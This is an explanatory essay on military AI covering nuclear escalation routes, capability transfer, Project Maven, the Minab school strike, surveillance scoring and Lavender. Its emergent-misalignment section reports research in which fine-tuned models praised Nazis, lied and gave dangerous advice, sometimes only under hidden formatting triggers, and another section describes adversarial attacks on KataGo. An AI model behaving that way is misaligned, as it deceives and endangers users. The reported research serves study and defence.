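An attacker who wanted to kill a million people with a swarm would first have to build it, whereas nuclear arsenals already exist. AI could therefore contribute to a catastrophe merely by making the use of nuclear weapons more likely. This is the main reason Maas and colleagues see a much higher potential for global catastrophe from the interaction of AI and nuclear weapons.

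An American war plan from 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries. If AI raised the chance of a war on that scale by a tenth of a percentage point, it would add 285,000 expected deaths, almost three times the casualties in the swarm's starting case. The tenth of a point is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. By one estimate, even a smaller war, with 100 nuclear explosions over cities and industrial areas, would produce enough smoke to damage harvests and put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, though scientists dispute the models.

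Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could raise the risk. The most direct is to let software authorise a launch or choose the targets. The Soviet Union came close with Perimeter, which could launch the country's missiles semi-automatically if it had been switched on in a crisis, its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. It still had a small number of human operators. Few governments now seem to want such a system, and senior American defence officials have said that a person will always take part in the decision.

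The other five don't require anyone to hand over the launch decision:

- AI speeds up a conflict, or leaders believe that the enemy's AI will, and they decide in a hurry.
- AI fails in something that nuclear forces depend on, such as the electricity grid.
- False information made with AI misleads the people who decide.
- Attackers use AI to break into nuclear command systems.
- AI helps one side find the other's missile submarines, which makes a first strike more tempting.

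Narrow military systems can lead to war in different ways. A government may attack because it thinks it can destroy the enemy's submarines, or because it believes a false warning. A third party could plant such a warning to set two rivals against each other. Human and machine failures could also combine to cause a launch that nobody had properly decided on.

Software that tracks submarines can be as narrow as software that recognises vehicles, and a small number of underwater drones carrying it might be enough to frighten a nuclear power. The scale view is therefore right that weapons can cause mass harm without broad capabilities, but in the nuclear case they may not need vast numbers either.

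The comparison is weaker because the six routes are hypothetical, and Maas and colleagues don't estimate how much any of them raises the chance of war. Some uses of AI might lower it. Russell lists better detection of surprise attacks among the military uses that could be beneficial, and a warning system with fewer false alarms would make leaders less likely to launch by mistake.

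## Does training on one military task produce other abilities?

Narrow military systems could grow broad by themselves only if training for one job gave them abilities for other jobs. Evidence from image classifiers and game-playing programs suggests this doesn't happen. Language models are a harder case, because they can already do many things before an army trains them further, and narrow training sometimes changes their behaviour on unrelated subjects.

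### Why a recogniser can't add a task in use

The last step of a typical image classifier is simple arithmetic. The earlier layers turn the picture into a list of numbers called features, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. The final layer then computes one score for each label:

zₖ = wₖ₁h₁ + wₖ₂h₂ + … + wₖₘhₘ + bₖ

Here h₁ to hₘ are the features, and the w's and bₖ are weights. A network with 512 features and ten vehicle labels has 10 × 513 = 5,130 weights in its final layer. A developer has to add another 513 weights for an eleventh label. Planning a route would need a different kind of output and software that could act on it.

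The existing weights normally stay fixed in use too, because a drone over a battlefield has no labelled answers to learn from and usually doesn't run the training algorithm. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes fixed weights as the common case for models in use. Engineers can build systems that keep learning in service, but they still have to choose the outputs and what counts as an error.

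A recogniser's features may contain more information than its labels. One of Shaya's networks was given only the ground around the vehicles and still classified most of the vehicles correctly, so an ordinary recogniser's features probably contain information about terrain as well as tanks. A developer could add a new output and train it to classify terrain, but until then the system cannot report the type of terrain in an image.

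### Transfer and forgetting

Reusing features in this way is called transfer learning, and it makes a related task easier to learn. To add the eleventh vehicle, a developer can leave the earlier layers unchanged and train only the final one, setting 5,643 weights rather than the millions in a typical full network. This usually takes far fewer labelled images. Transfer works best when the two tasks depend on similar patterns. Shapes that distinguish tanks also help identify trucks, but they are little use for sorting intercepted messages.

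Even a closely related task can need a lot of retraining. KataGo is the strongest publicly available program for Go, which people normally play on a board of 19 by 19 lines. According to *Extra Networks*, a download page on KataGo's site, the official networks start to play nonsensically on boards more than 30 lines wide. A volunteer spent months training them further, and the resulting network almost always beats them on boards that large. Starting from the official networks was presumably still much better than starting from an untrained one.

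Further training can also destroy old abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The old and new tasks share one set of weights, and training on the new task adjusts those weights without counting errors on the old one. This may be why the detector that Liezenga and colleagues trained further on drone footage got worse at ground views as it got better at aerial views.

The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing examples of the old task into the new training data. The algorithm then reduces

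L = L_new + λ × L_old

where L_new and L_old are the errors on the two tasks and λ sets how much the old one counts. Developers therefore have to make an effort just to preserve a model's range, and narrow training without that effort tends to reduce it.

### One method, separate systems

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, used a single general algorithm to reach superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But DeepMind trained a separate, narrow network for each game, and the Go network couldn't play chess.

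KataGo's training follows the same method. Given a position, the network estimates the probability of each possible next move and who will win. A search program uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue, and picks a move. After many games against itself, the network gets better at predicting the search's choice of move and the winner. Developers can use this procedure for other games by changing the rules and the form of the moves. An army could likewise apply one training method to missile defence and to supply planning, but it would get two narrow systems.

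Even within one game, superhuman skill can have large gaps. Wang and colleagues used an AlphaZero-style method to train an adversarial opponent against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, because KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. Human experts learned to copy this strategy without a computer's help and beat several other superhuman programs with it.

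KataGo's developer began adding positions of this kind to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others, and newly trained adversaries beat all three:

- Training on the trap positions cut the original adversary's win rate to zero. Further training of the adversary, with 8% of the compute spent on the defence, brought its win rate back up to 92%.
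- After nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, the defended program could beat all but the last of the adversaries from those rounds. A fresh adversary still won 81% of games at a moderate search setting, with less than 5% of the program's training compute.
- A vision transformer, a different type of network, also lost to ring attacks.

Later designs have made the original attack less reliable without making KataGo immune to it.

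These results count against the idea that great skill at a task turns into general understanding. Tseng and colleagues point out that KataGo failed to learn a feature of the board that amateurs learn easily, even after training that included many examples. The results also suggest that a narrow military system may outperform people against ordinary opponents and still lose to an enemy who has studied it. The attackers didn't need KataGo's weights, only a copy they could run as often as they liked, and an army might get a copy of its enemy's system by capturing a drone.

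### Language models trained for military work

A language model can be given new tasks as text, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of answers as a recogniser is. Fine-tuning it on military material could in principle improve its other abilities. In studies so far, this has mostly improved military knowledge and changed little else.

Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, started with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. They trained it on American military doctrine and government documents, then on 255,000 questions and answers about doctrine and defence news, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers. The defence company Hanwha Systems provided 96% of the project's funding.

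| Stage | Multiple-choice defence questions | Average of five general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.0% | 64.0 |
| After military documents | 78.5% | 63.0 |
| After questions and answers | 85.1% | 61.1 |
| After better and worse answers | 86.0% | 63.4 |

On the defence questions, the finished model beat a general model almost four times its size, which scored 78.1%, but not GPT-5, which scored 92.2%. On the general tests, which include science questions and school mathematics, it scored slightly lower than the original model. Park and colleagues' published averages show a small gain, but they include a sixth test that the original model didn't take.

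The model kept most of its general ability partly because much of its training wasn't military. In the first round of question-and-answer training, almost four in five examples were general (939,000, compared with 255,000 on defence), and the share was even larger in the final stage.

FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues report a similar pattern in *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025). Their company, EdgeRunner AI, wanted a model that soldiers could run on a laptop without a network, so it fine-tuned an open-weight OpenAI model on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They compared the result with GPT-5 on four military tests, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Their model did significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in two, with no significant difference in the other seven.

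Some of those ties are weak evidence of equal ability. At medium effort, the EdgeRunner model had a 39% higher error rate than GPT-5 on the cyber operations test, but with only 142 questions the difference wasn't statistically significant. The company also keeps its military tests secret for national security reasons.

The general tests are better evidence of whether the training broadened the model's abilities. In 18 comparisons, covering six tests at three effort levels, the fine-tuned model did significantly worse than the original once and never significantly better. At the company's 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant difference in that many comparisons. FitzGerald and colleagues say they aimed to add knowledge rather than improve reasoning. When they added machine-written examples of reasoning to the training data, performance got worse.

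A French project, *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025), adapted the open-weight model Mistral 7B to defence. It reports that the adapted model knew more about defence and performed about as well, or sometimes better, on general tasks. Any general gain may have come from the deliberately varied instructions in the training data.

Fine-tuning can also make a small model better than general models at one narrow job. In *SAMChat* (2025), a model with 2 billion weights, tuned to recognise secluded military sites in aerial images, found about 48% of them. A general model with 72 billion weights found 7.4%, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 each found around 33%. Newer general models may do better, but the result helps explain why an army might want a narrow model even when it already has a broad one.

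Large models sometimes gain abilities that nobody specifically trained them to have. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4, which could navigate a map and draw a picture by writing code. Those abilities came from training on an enormous range of material. Hickey, writing from OpenAI, argues that this breadth makes it much cheaper to move a general model from civilian to military work than to repurpose a narrow one. For instance, a model that helps doctors with diagnosis could be adapted to sort casualties on a battlefield.

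### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can have surprisingly wide effects on a general model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

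The experiment had two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so the result depended on both the insecure code and the context in which the model learned to write it.

Researchers have since found the effect with other models and subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) repeated the experiment with 6,000 coding requests, then with wrong advice in eight other fields, including law, health and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed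 robbing a bank first.

The rate of harmful answers varies widely between experiments. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a model with 3 billion weights, each on a different kind of bad advice, and collected 1,344 answers from each on other subjects. An AI judge rated 26.8% of the answers as misaligned after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after training on extreme sports. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the rate for a model with 7 billion weights went from under 5% to over 40%. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary chat, and only one of six models showed a significant effect, at 18%.

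Emergent misalignment shows a disposition spreading inside an already general model, not a narrow model gaining abilities. GPT-4o already had information about bank robbery before it was trained on car maintenance advice, and the training made it more likely to offer that information as advice.

Evidence from inside the models supports this reading. The OpenAI group found a pattern of internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned without any fine-tuning. When they weakened it in the misaligned models, harmful answers became less common. Haseeb and Tahir identified five small components in each of their models and restored their original behaviour. In a test of just nine questions, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one.

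Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that forgetting may also be involved. Fine-tuning could overwrite a model's earlier safety training, so that patterns from its original training data return. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree when the OpenAI group fine-tuned it.

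Researchers disagree somewhat over how easily developers can undo the change. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, used up to 10,000 and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they told the model to format its answers like computer code, 0.41% of the answers were still misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

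Mixing good and bad examples from the start can leave a larger hidden effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples that were 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. Almost all of its answers to the standard questions looked normal, but 22.3% were misaligned under the code-like instructions. They also trained a model on poisonous fish recipes mixed with safe recipes for other food. It gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

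These findings don't mean that military fine-tuning makes models malicious, because accurate doctrine is not bad advice, and the original control with legitimate requests suggests that stating a lawful purpose helps. But it may not help completely. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on that control data, still gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions came with a similar educational note. The general tests in *SALUTE* and *EdgeRunner 20B* measure knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, so they could easily miss this kind of misalignment.

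### Which systems could broaden through training?

A model can take on a new task only if it can produce the outputs the task requires and its training has given it something useful to build on. Vehicle recognisers, missile seekers and submarine trackers usually don't meet the first condition. More training can make these systems more accurate but won't turn them into planners, though developers can reuse their learned features in a new system.

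Programs that learn by playing against themselves are limited by the game their developers set. A simulated war that included supply, diplomacy and cyberattacks would require many skills, so training on this single task could produce a broadly capable system. That breadth would come from the simulation, which developers would have to make realistic enough for the skills to work outside it.

It is less clear whether training robots and drones on one task gives them other abilities. A model that turns camera images and instructions into movements can use the same type of output for many tasks, much as a language model uses text. Training it on many tasks could therefore help it with a new one that combines familiar movements. Boulanin writes that generative AI could let robots draw on general knowledge of the world and apply skills learned in one setting to another. These are possibilities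 rather than results from weapons tests. Boulanin also warns that such a system might form intermediate goals that its commander never intended.

General-purpose models can broaden the most because they meet both conditions before an army receives them. Military fine-tuning mainly adds knowledge, while larger gains in ability are more likely to come with a new version from the developer. An army therefore has reason to test each new version on tasks it did not request. After fine-tuning, it should also ask the model about unrelated subjects, once in ordinary language and once in the format of the military training data.

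## How Project Maven grew from image recognition into a targeting platform

Training an image recogniser rarely enables it to do new kinds of task, but people can build other software around it. The best-documented example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It grew into a platform called Maven Smart System, which by 2026 let American officers find a target, choose a weapon and order the strike on one screen. People added these functions in four overlapping stages.

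| Stage | What people added | Who added it | What increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, from 2017 | Models that label objects in drone video | A Pentagon team, with Google until 2018 and other contractors afterwards | Reach |
| Data fusion, from about 2020 | Satellite images, radar and many other feeds on one map | The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Palantir and other companies | Mainly reach |
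| Strike planning, in use by 2024 | Ranking of weapons, approval requests, strike orders, damage reports | The same corps and companies | Range, and autonomy slightly |
| Language models, from late 2024 | Answers to written questions, proposed plans, tools that users build themselves | Palantir and Anthropic | Mainly range |

### Detecting objects

Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work set up Project Maven with a memo and put Marine colonel Drew Cukor in charge, according to Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). By December 2017, people had labelled 150,000 images by hand to train its models, according to *Project Maven* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Google left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over the work, as Defense One (2026) recounts.

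At this stage the software did one kind of task, and analysts decided what to do with the results. The software let them search footage that nobody had had time to watch.

The detectors seem to have stayed narrow. In one set of tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. The training data emphasised deserts, and the success rate fell elsewhere, much as Shaya's radar network did badly on new terrain. Newer detectors may be better, but Maven probably didn't become so useful by 2024 because it recognised objects better than people.

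### Joining the data

In an interview quoted by CSIS, Cukor described the older way of working as 97% collecting data and 3% analysing it. Taken literally, these figures mean that image recognition that made the analysis instant would have sped up the whole job by only about 3%, while removing the collecting would have made it 33 times as fast. The figures are a founder's recollection rather than a measurement, but they help explain why Maven grew by connecting systems.

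The Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to the project, but Cukor was more interested in linking intelligence to operations. He found partners in the 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises around the world. Together they turned the project towards artillery. From 2020 the corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. One of the corps's generals said in a conference speech that the original aim was to run AI on surveillance data, identify possible targets and pass them digitally to whoever would fire (MeriTalk, 2024).

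According to Probasco, contractors did much of this work, with at least 21 software and AI companies taking part. They delivered changes in 90-day cycles, timed so that soldiers could try them in the next exercise. One contractor, ECS Federal, recruited the others and sometimes helped the Pentagon have two of them compete on the same job. The contracts set goals instead of fixed requirements, which let the team drop the original intelligence application and pursue targeting. The switch annoyed some people in the intelligence community, who had other plans for the money.

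Maven gained more data feeds as other services connected their own tools in October 2021 and the Space Force joined in February 2023. By 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Unnamed industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Each new source can extend what the system observes without any change to the vehicle detector's weights.

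### Planning strikes on the same screen

The platform took on new tasks when its builders connected the map to the process for ordering fire. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a detector draws a yellow box around a possible target and a user selects it. The software then compares available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the attack and watch the result through the same sensors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

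This greatly expanded what the platform could do but only slightly increased its autonomy. The software proposes and ranks options, but a person still selects the target, and in the version Probasco studied, the request goes to the chain of command for approval.

Probasco also reports the best-known result, that the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 and that many regard as the most efficient in American history. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the exercises, so the comparison has more support than a marketing claim. But Probasco deliberately omitted operational details and gives no speed or accuracy figures for the comparison. Exercises also have fewer surprises than wars, and targeting errors in them don't kill anyone.

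Army leaders hope that a unit can eventually make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people split that work equally, with one person making each decision, they would have an average of 72 seconds per decision.

### Adding language models

In November 2023, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had taken over Maven's image analysis, was considering models that could answer written questions about images. The agency's Maven director warned that such technologies still had problems, according to Breaking Defense's *Now that Maven is a program of record, NGA looks at LLMs*. A year later, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks.

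A user can now ask about a battle in ordinary English instead of searching the map. Maven's former chief technology officer at the agency told Manson that language models also look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible responses. Other models help with paperwork, such as deciding which intelligence an ally may see. Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe assistants for particular jobs and a tool called Maven Logic that lets users build new functions without writing code.

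During the strikes on Iran, Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). It is unclear from that description how much Claude contributed to any one strike. It could have proposed a target, or summarised a file about a target that analysts had chosen years before.

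The evidence for faster targeting at this stage is weak. An unnamed official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models had made it another five times as fast. Together, these would be a fiftyfold gain, but the official gave no test or baseline. One of Palantir's best-known demonstrations, from 2023, showed an imagined scenario with functions the company still planned to build.

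### From exercises to the whole military

The number of users is easier to check. Maven had more than 20,000 in May 2025 (MeriTalk, 2025). Pentagon official James Mazol put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Palantir says the total has doubled every six months for more than two years. Starting from 20,000, that rate would give about 50,000 in January and 127,000 in September, so the claim fits the official counts fairly well. These figures show demand for the platform, but not whether its users make better decisions.

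The Pentagon signed a $480 million contract for Maven in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in March 2026 that the system become a program of record, an approved programme with its own budget line. The Pentagon then asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to widen access, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October.

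A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the next change to watch is whether Maven becomes a command-and-control platform. Today it can suggest targets for people to review. The official worried that the military might start "doing targeting off of it" instead. That would greatly increase the platform's autonomy, even if it gained no new kind of task.

### One target every 86 seconds

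The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. In its first 24 hours the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what had been possible before the system. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the average gap was:

86,400 seconds / 1,000 targets = 86.4 seconds per target

Over the first 38 days the military struck 13,000 targets, according to Stanley, or about one every four minutes.

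A rate of 1,000 targets a day averages out to one every 86 seconds across the whole force. Individual decisions may have taken longer, because many teams can work at once and analysts had prepared some of the targets long before the war. If one team needs an hour to check a target properly, checking 1,000 a day would keep about 42 teams busy around the clock. At four hours each, it would take about 167 teams. There appears to be no public figure for how many teams the military had or how long they spent on each target.

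The effect of errors also grows with the number of proposed targets. If 1% are wrong, reviewers have one error to find at 100 targets a day and ten at 1,000. Unless the staff grows, they also have a tenth of the time to check each target.

A high strike count also does not mean military success. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former State Department official Steven Feldstein says leaders confused speed and scale with victory. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

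### Did speed weaken human checking?

One of the strikes on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead, while a Bloomberg investigation counted at least 123 children. The school had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate school entrance, but the American target database still held the old information.

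The military had chances to catch this. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings on the Pentagon's target-development platform to recheck old intelligence. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The military also missed a note saying that the site was a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

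Critics say that speed overrode judgement. Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war, according to KEYT, a broadcaster that carried the report. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary in a partisan newsletter, reports that in September Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who blamed the strike on old intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Researchers call the human part of this problem automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily.

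Defenders reply that AI didn't cause the mistake. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials attributed it to outdated data maintained by people. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, insisted that humans approved the strike, according to Particle News' *Pentagon probes AI role after US strike on Iranian school*. An article in Lawfare also blames the Defense Department's conduct, and notes that a misidentification led to a 2021 American strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians.

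The defenders can credibly reject the claim that a detector mistook a school for a naval base, because public accounts attribute the error to an old database entry. They respond less convincingly to the criticism about speed. A person approved the strike, but approval protects civilians only if that person has current information and time to question it. Semafor itself notes that reviewers who saw only the old data had little reason to doubt the target.

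Maven can also increase the temptation to skip checking old entries. According to Semafor, it cuts strike planning from hours or days to minutes. If an analyst still needs an hour to check an old entry, that check becomes the main delay, as the approving officer did in Gwern's argument about autonomy. This is an inference about incentives, and the released evidence doesn't show that commanders with slower software would have heeded the warnings.

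More automation might help here. Some targeting experts hope that software could compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and flag a school for human review. That would catch some errors like the one at Minab, provided that commanders then stopped to look. Soldiers did something similar by hand in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, switching off an algorithm when they noticed it had become less accurate. It is encouraging that trained users can do this, but the exercises were built around regular feedback, which isn't available on the opening day of a war.

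### Limits of the wider command programme

Maven is part of a much larger plan, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, to connect American sensors, weapons and commanders on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that six years after work on the plan began, the armed services were pursuing projects largely in isolation and without clear goals. The GAO warned that the capability would probably arrive much more slowly as a result, "if at all". One of its three recommendations was a framework to guide investment and measure progress.

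According to CSIS's summary of the audit, the services also duplicated one another's work, followed restrictive rules on sharing data and knew too little about the lessons of earlier experiments. Some of these problems may have eased since the audit came out, because Feinberg's later order was partly an attempt to centralise the work.

Other limits remained in September 2026. Mazol said the Pentagon was short of secure computing power because it can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres. A platform that helps strike 13,000 targets also can't necessarily help replace the missiles used. Stanley said the department was very good at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains, all the way back to manufacturers, for a long war.

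This suggests that integration does not spread by itself once it has started. Even with strong demand and a large budget, people have to agree on data formats, grant access and pay for each connection.

### Where people could have reviewed the changes

Maven supports the human-choice view on the main point, because people expanded the system and its detectors did not learn to rank aircraft or write plans on their own. Officers directed the project towards artillery, contractors connected the feeds, Palantir brought in a language model, and Feinberg made the result permanent. Competition also played a part, since Cukor spoke of an AI arms race and Mazol says everyone who sees the system wants it. But that pressure produced a platform that can do many more tasks and is only slightly more autonomous.

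Each of those decisions was a chance to ask for a new review. The change from intelligence to artillery was probably the most important, because a labeling error that would only waste an analyst's time in a video can kill people in a strike request. An official could have required new accuracy tests then, in the kinds of terrain where the system would operate. Connecting a language model was another natural time for a review, since tests of a vehicle detector don't measure how well a chatbot judges an enemy's intentions.

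The way the Pentagon bought Maven made such pauses less likely. Probasco admires the flexible contracts because they let soldiers and engineers change direction quickly, and she told DefenseScoop that the system owed its success to having very little structure. The Pentagon's inspector general also praised the team's contract management in 2022, but asked it to document its methods more thoroughly. Maven now has a budget line, which lets Congress ask questions regularly, and Probasco thinks Congress would now want more oversight of some of the system's uses. But when DefenseScoop asked about Maven's handover between agencies, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security.

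Tools such as Maven Logic also let users build functions themselves, so the platform may gain capabilities between contracts, without a purchase for anyone to examine. Reviewing every small tool would be impractical. A more workable rule would require a named official to approve any change that connects the software to a new weapon, gives it a new source of data about people, or removes a step at which somebody checks a target. The same rule could require a commander who wants to bypass a warning like those before Minab to record the reason and get a second person to agree.

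## From finding targets to watching populations

Maven Smart System puts many sensor feeds on one map, but its detectors only label a figure in a drone video as a person, without identifying who it is. To watch a population, a government also has to identify people and follow them over time. It has to add a way to recognise the same person on different sensors, links to other records, a score for each person, and a store of data on everyone.

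### How targeting software becomes surveillance software

A vehicle recogniser needs a new output and more training for every new label. Face recognition avoids this. A network turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, and developers train it so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. To compare lists a and b, the software calculates

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

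Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, and the software reports a match when it is above some threshold. An operator can therefore add someone to a watch list with one photograph and no retraining, so the same narrow model works for ten people or ten million.

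At that scale, even a low error rate produces many false matches. Suppose cameras capture a million faces a day and the software compares each with a watch list of 10,000 people, making ten billion comparisons. If one in a million gives a false match, the police get 10,000 false matches a day.

Cameras lose track of people indoors, but phones keep reporting their position to the network. The subscriber's record links the phone to a name, and the name leads to an address, relatives, payments and messages. Any of these links can be wrong, for instance because two people share a name or someone bought the phone second-hand.

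The software can then learn from the records of known members of a group which traits, such as changing phones often, are more common among them than among everyone else. It gives each person a score based on those traits, and an official decides how high a score makes someone a suspect.

All this requires data on people nobody suspects. The program needs ordinary people's data for comparison, and an investigator who identifies a suspect today will want to know where that person was last month. Storage is no longer much of an obstacle. Recording the positions of 10 million phones every five minutes produces 2.88 billion records a day. At 50 bytes per record, a year of records takes up about 53 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives.

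### Why most of the people flagged may be innocent

When a government searches a whole population for a few people, even an accurate system can flag mostly the wrong ones. Suppose 10,000 of a country's 10 million people are real targets. A system that catches 90% of them flags 9,000 correctly and misses 1,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990,000 people, that adds 99,900 false flags. The share of flagged people who are targets is

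9,000 / (9,000 + 99,900) ≈ 8%

The other rows of the table each change one part of the example.

| Case | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| System wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| A second, independent check with the same error rates | 8,100 | 999 | 89% |
| Search covers only 100,000 people, 5,000 of them targets | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |

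A second check helps a great deal, but only if its errors are independent of the first system's. An analyst who looks at the same phone records will tend to repeat the same mistakes. In the last row, investigators start from other evidence, such as a witness or an intercepted message. They find half as many targets, but they leave 9.9 million people out of the search.

An 8% success rate may be tolerable if a flag only prompts a careful analyst to look more closely, but it would be disastrous if a flag led directly to an arrest or an air strike.

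### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known case of scoring a population for military targeting is Lavender, an Israeli system that Abraham (2024) described in *Lavender* for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and, as Progressive Hub notes, were directly involved in using AI to generate targets. +972 also shared their accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024). The officers remained anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily check their accounts.

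According to these officers, Lavender drew on mass surveillance of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents and rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, a number that depended on where the army set the threshold.

A program called Where's Daddy? tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they returned home, often to their families, The Conversation reports. According to Nordot, the officers said the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-level Hamas member, and as many as 100 in a strike on a commander.

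Early in the war, officers could adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had marked someone or looking at the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that it was a man, according to an extract from the investigation in Longreads (2024). At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At an hour per name, it would take more than 18 years.

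The officers also told Abraham that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender right about 90% of the time. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. The 90% is much higher than the 8% in the worked example because Lavender would have wrongly flagged only about 0.16% of the people in Gaza who were not militants. But a flag from Lavender could lead to the bombing of a family's home. The 90% also depends on whom the army counted as a militant. Abraham's sources said that Lavender had sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

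The Israeli army rejected this account in statements to +972 and the Guardian. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful. It said officers assessed the expected civilian harm separately for each strike and did not attack when that harm would be excessive.

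These accounts are partly compatible, since software that cross-references records could also rank the people in them. They conflict over whether analysts checked the results. The army's rules can't settle that, because the officers say the checks were a formality. Records of how long reviewers spent on each name, and how many names they rejected, would be much better evidence.

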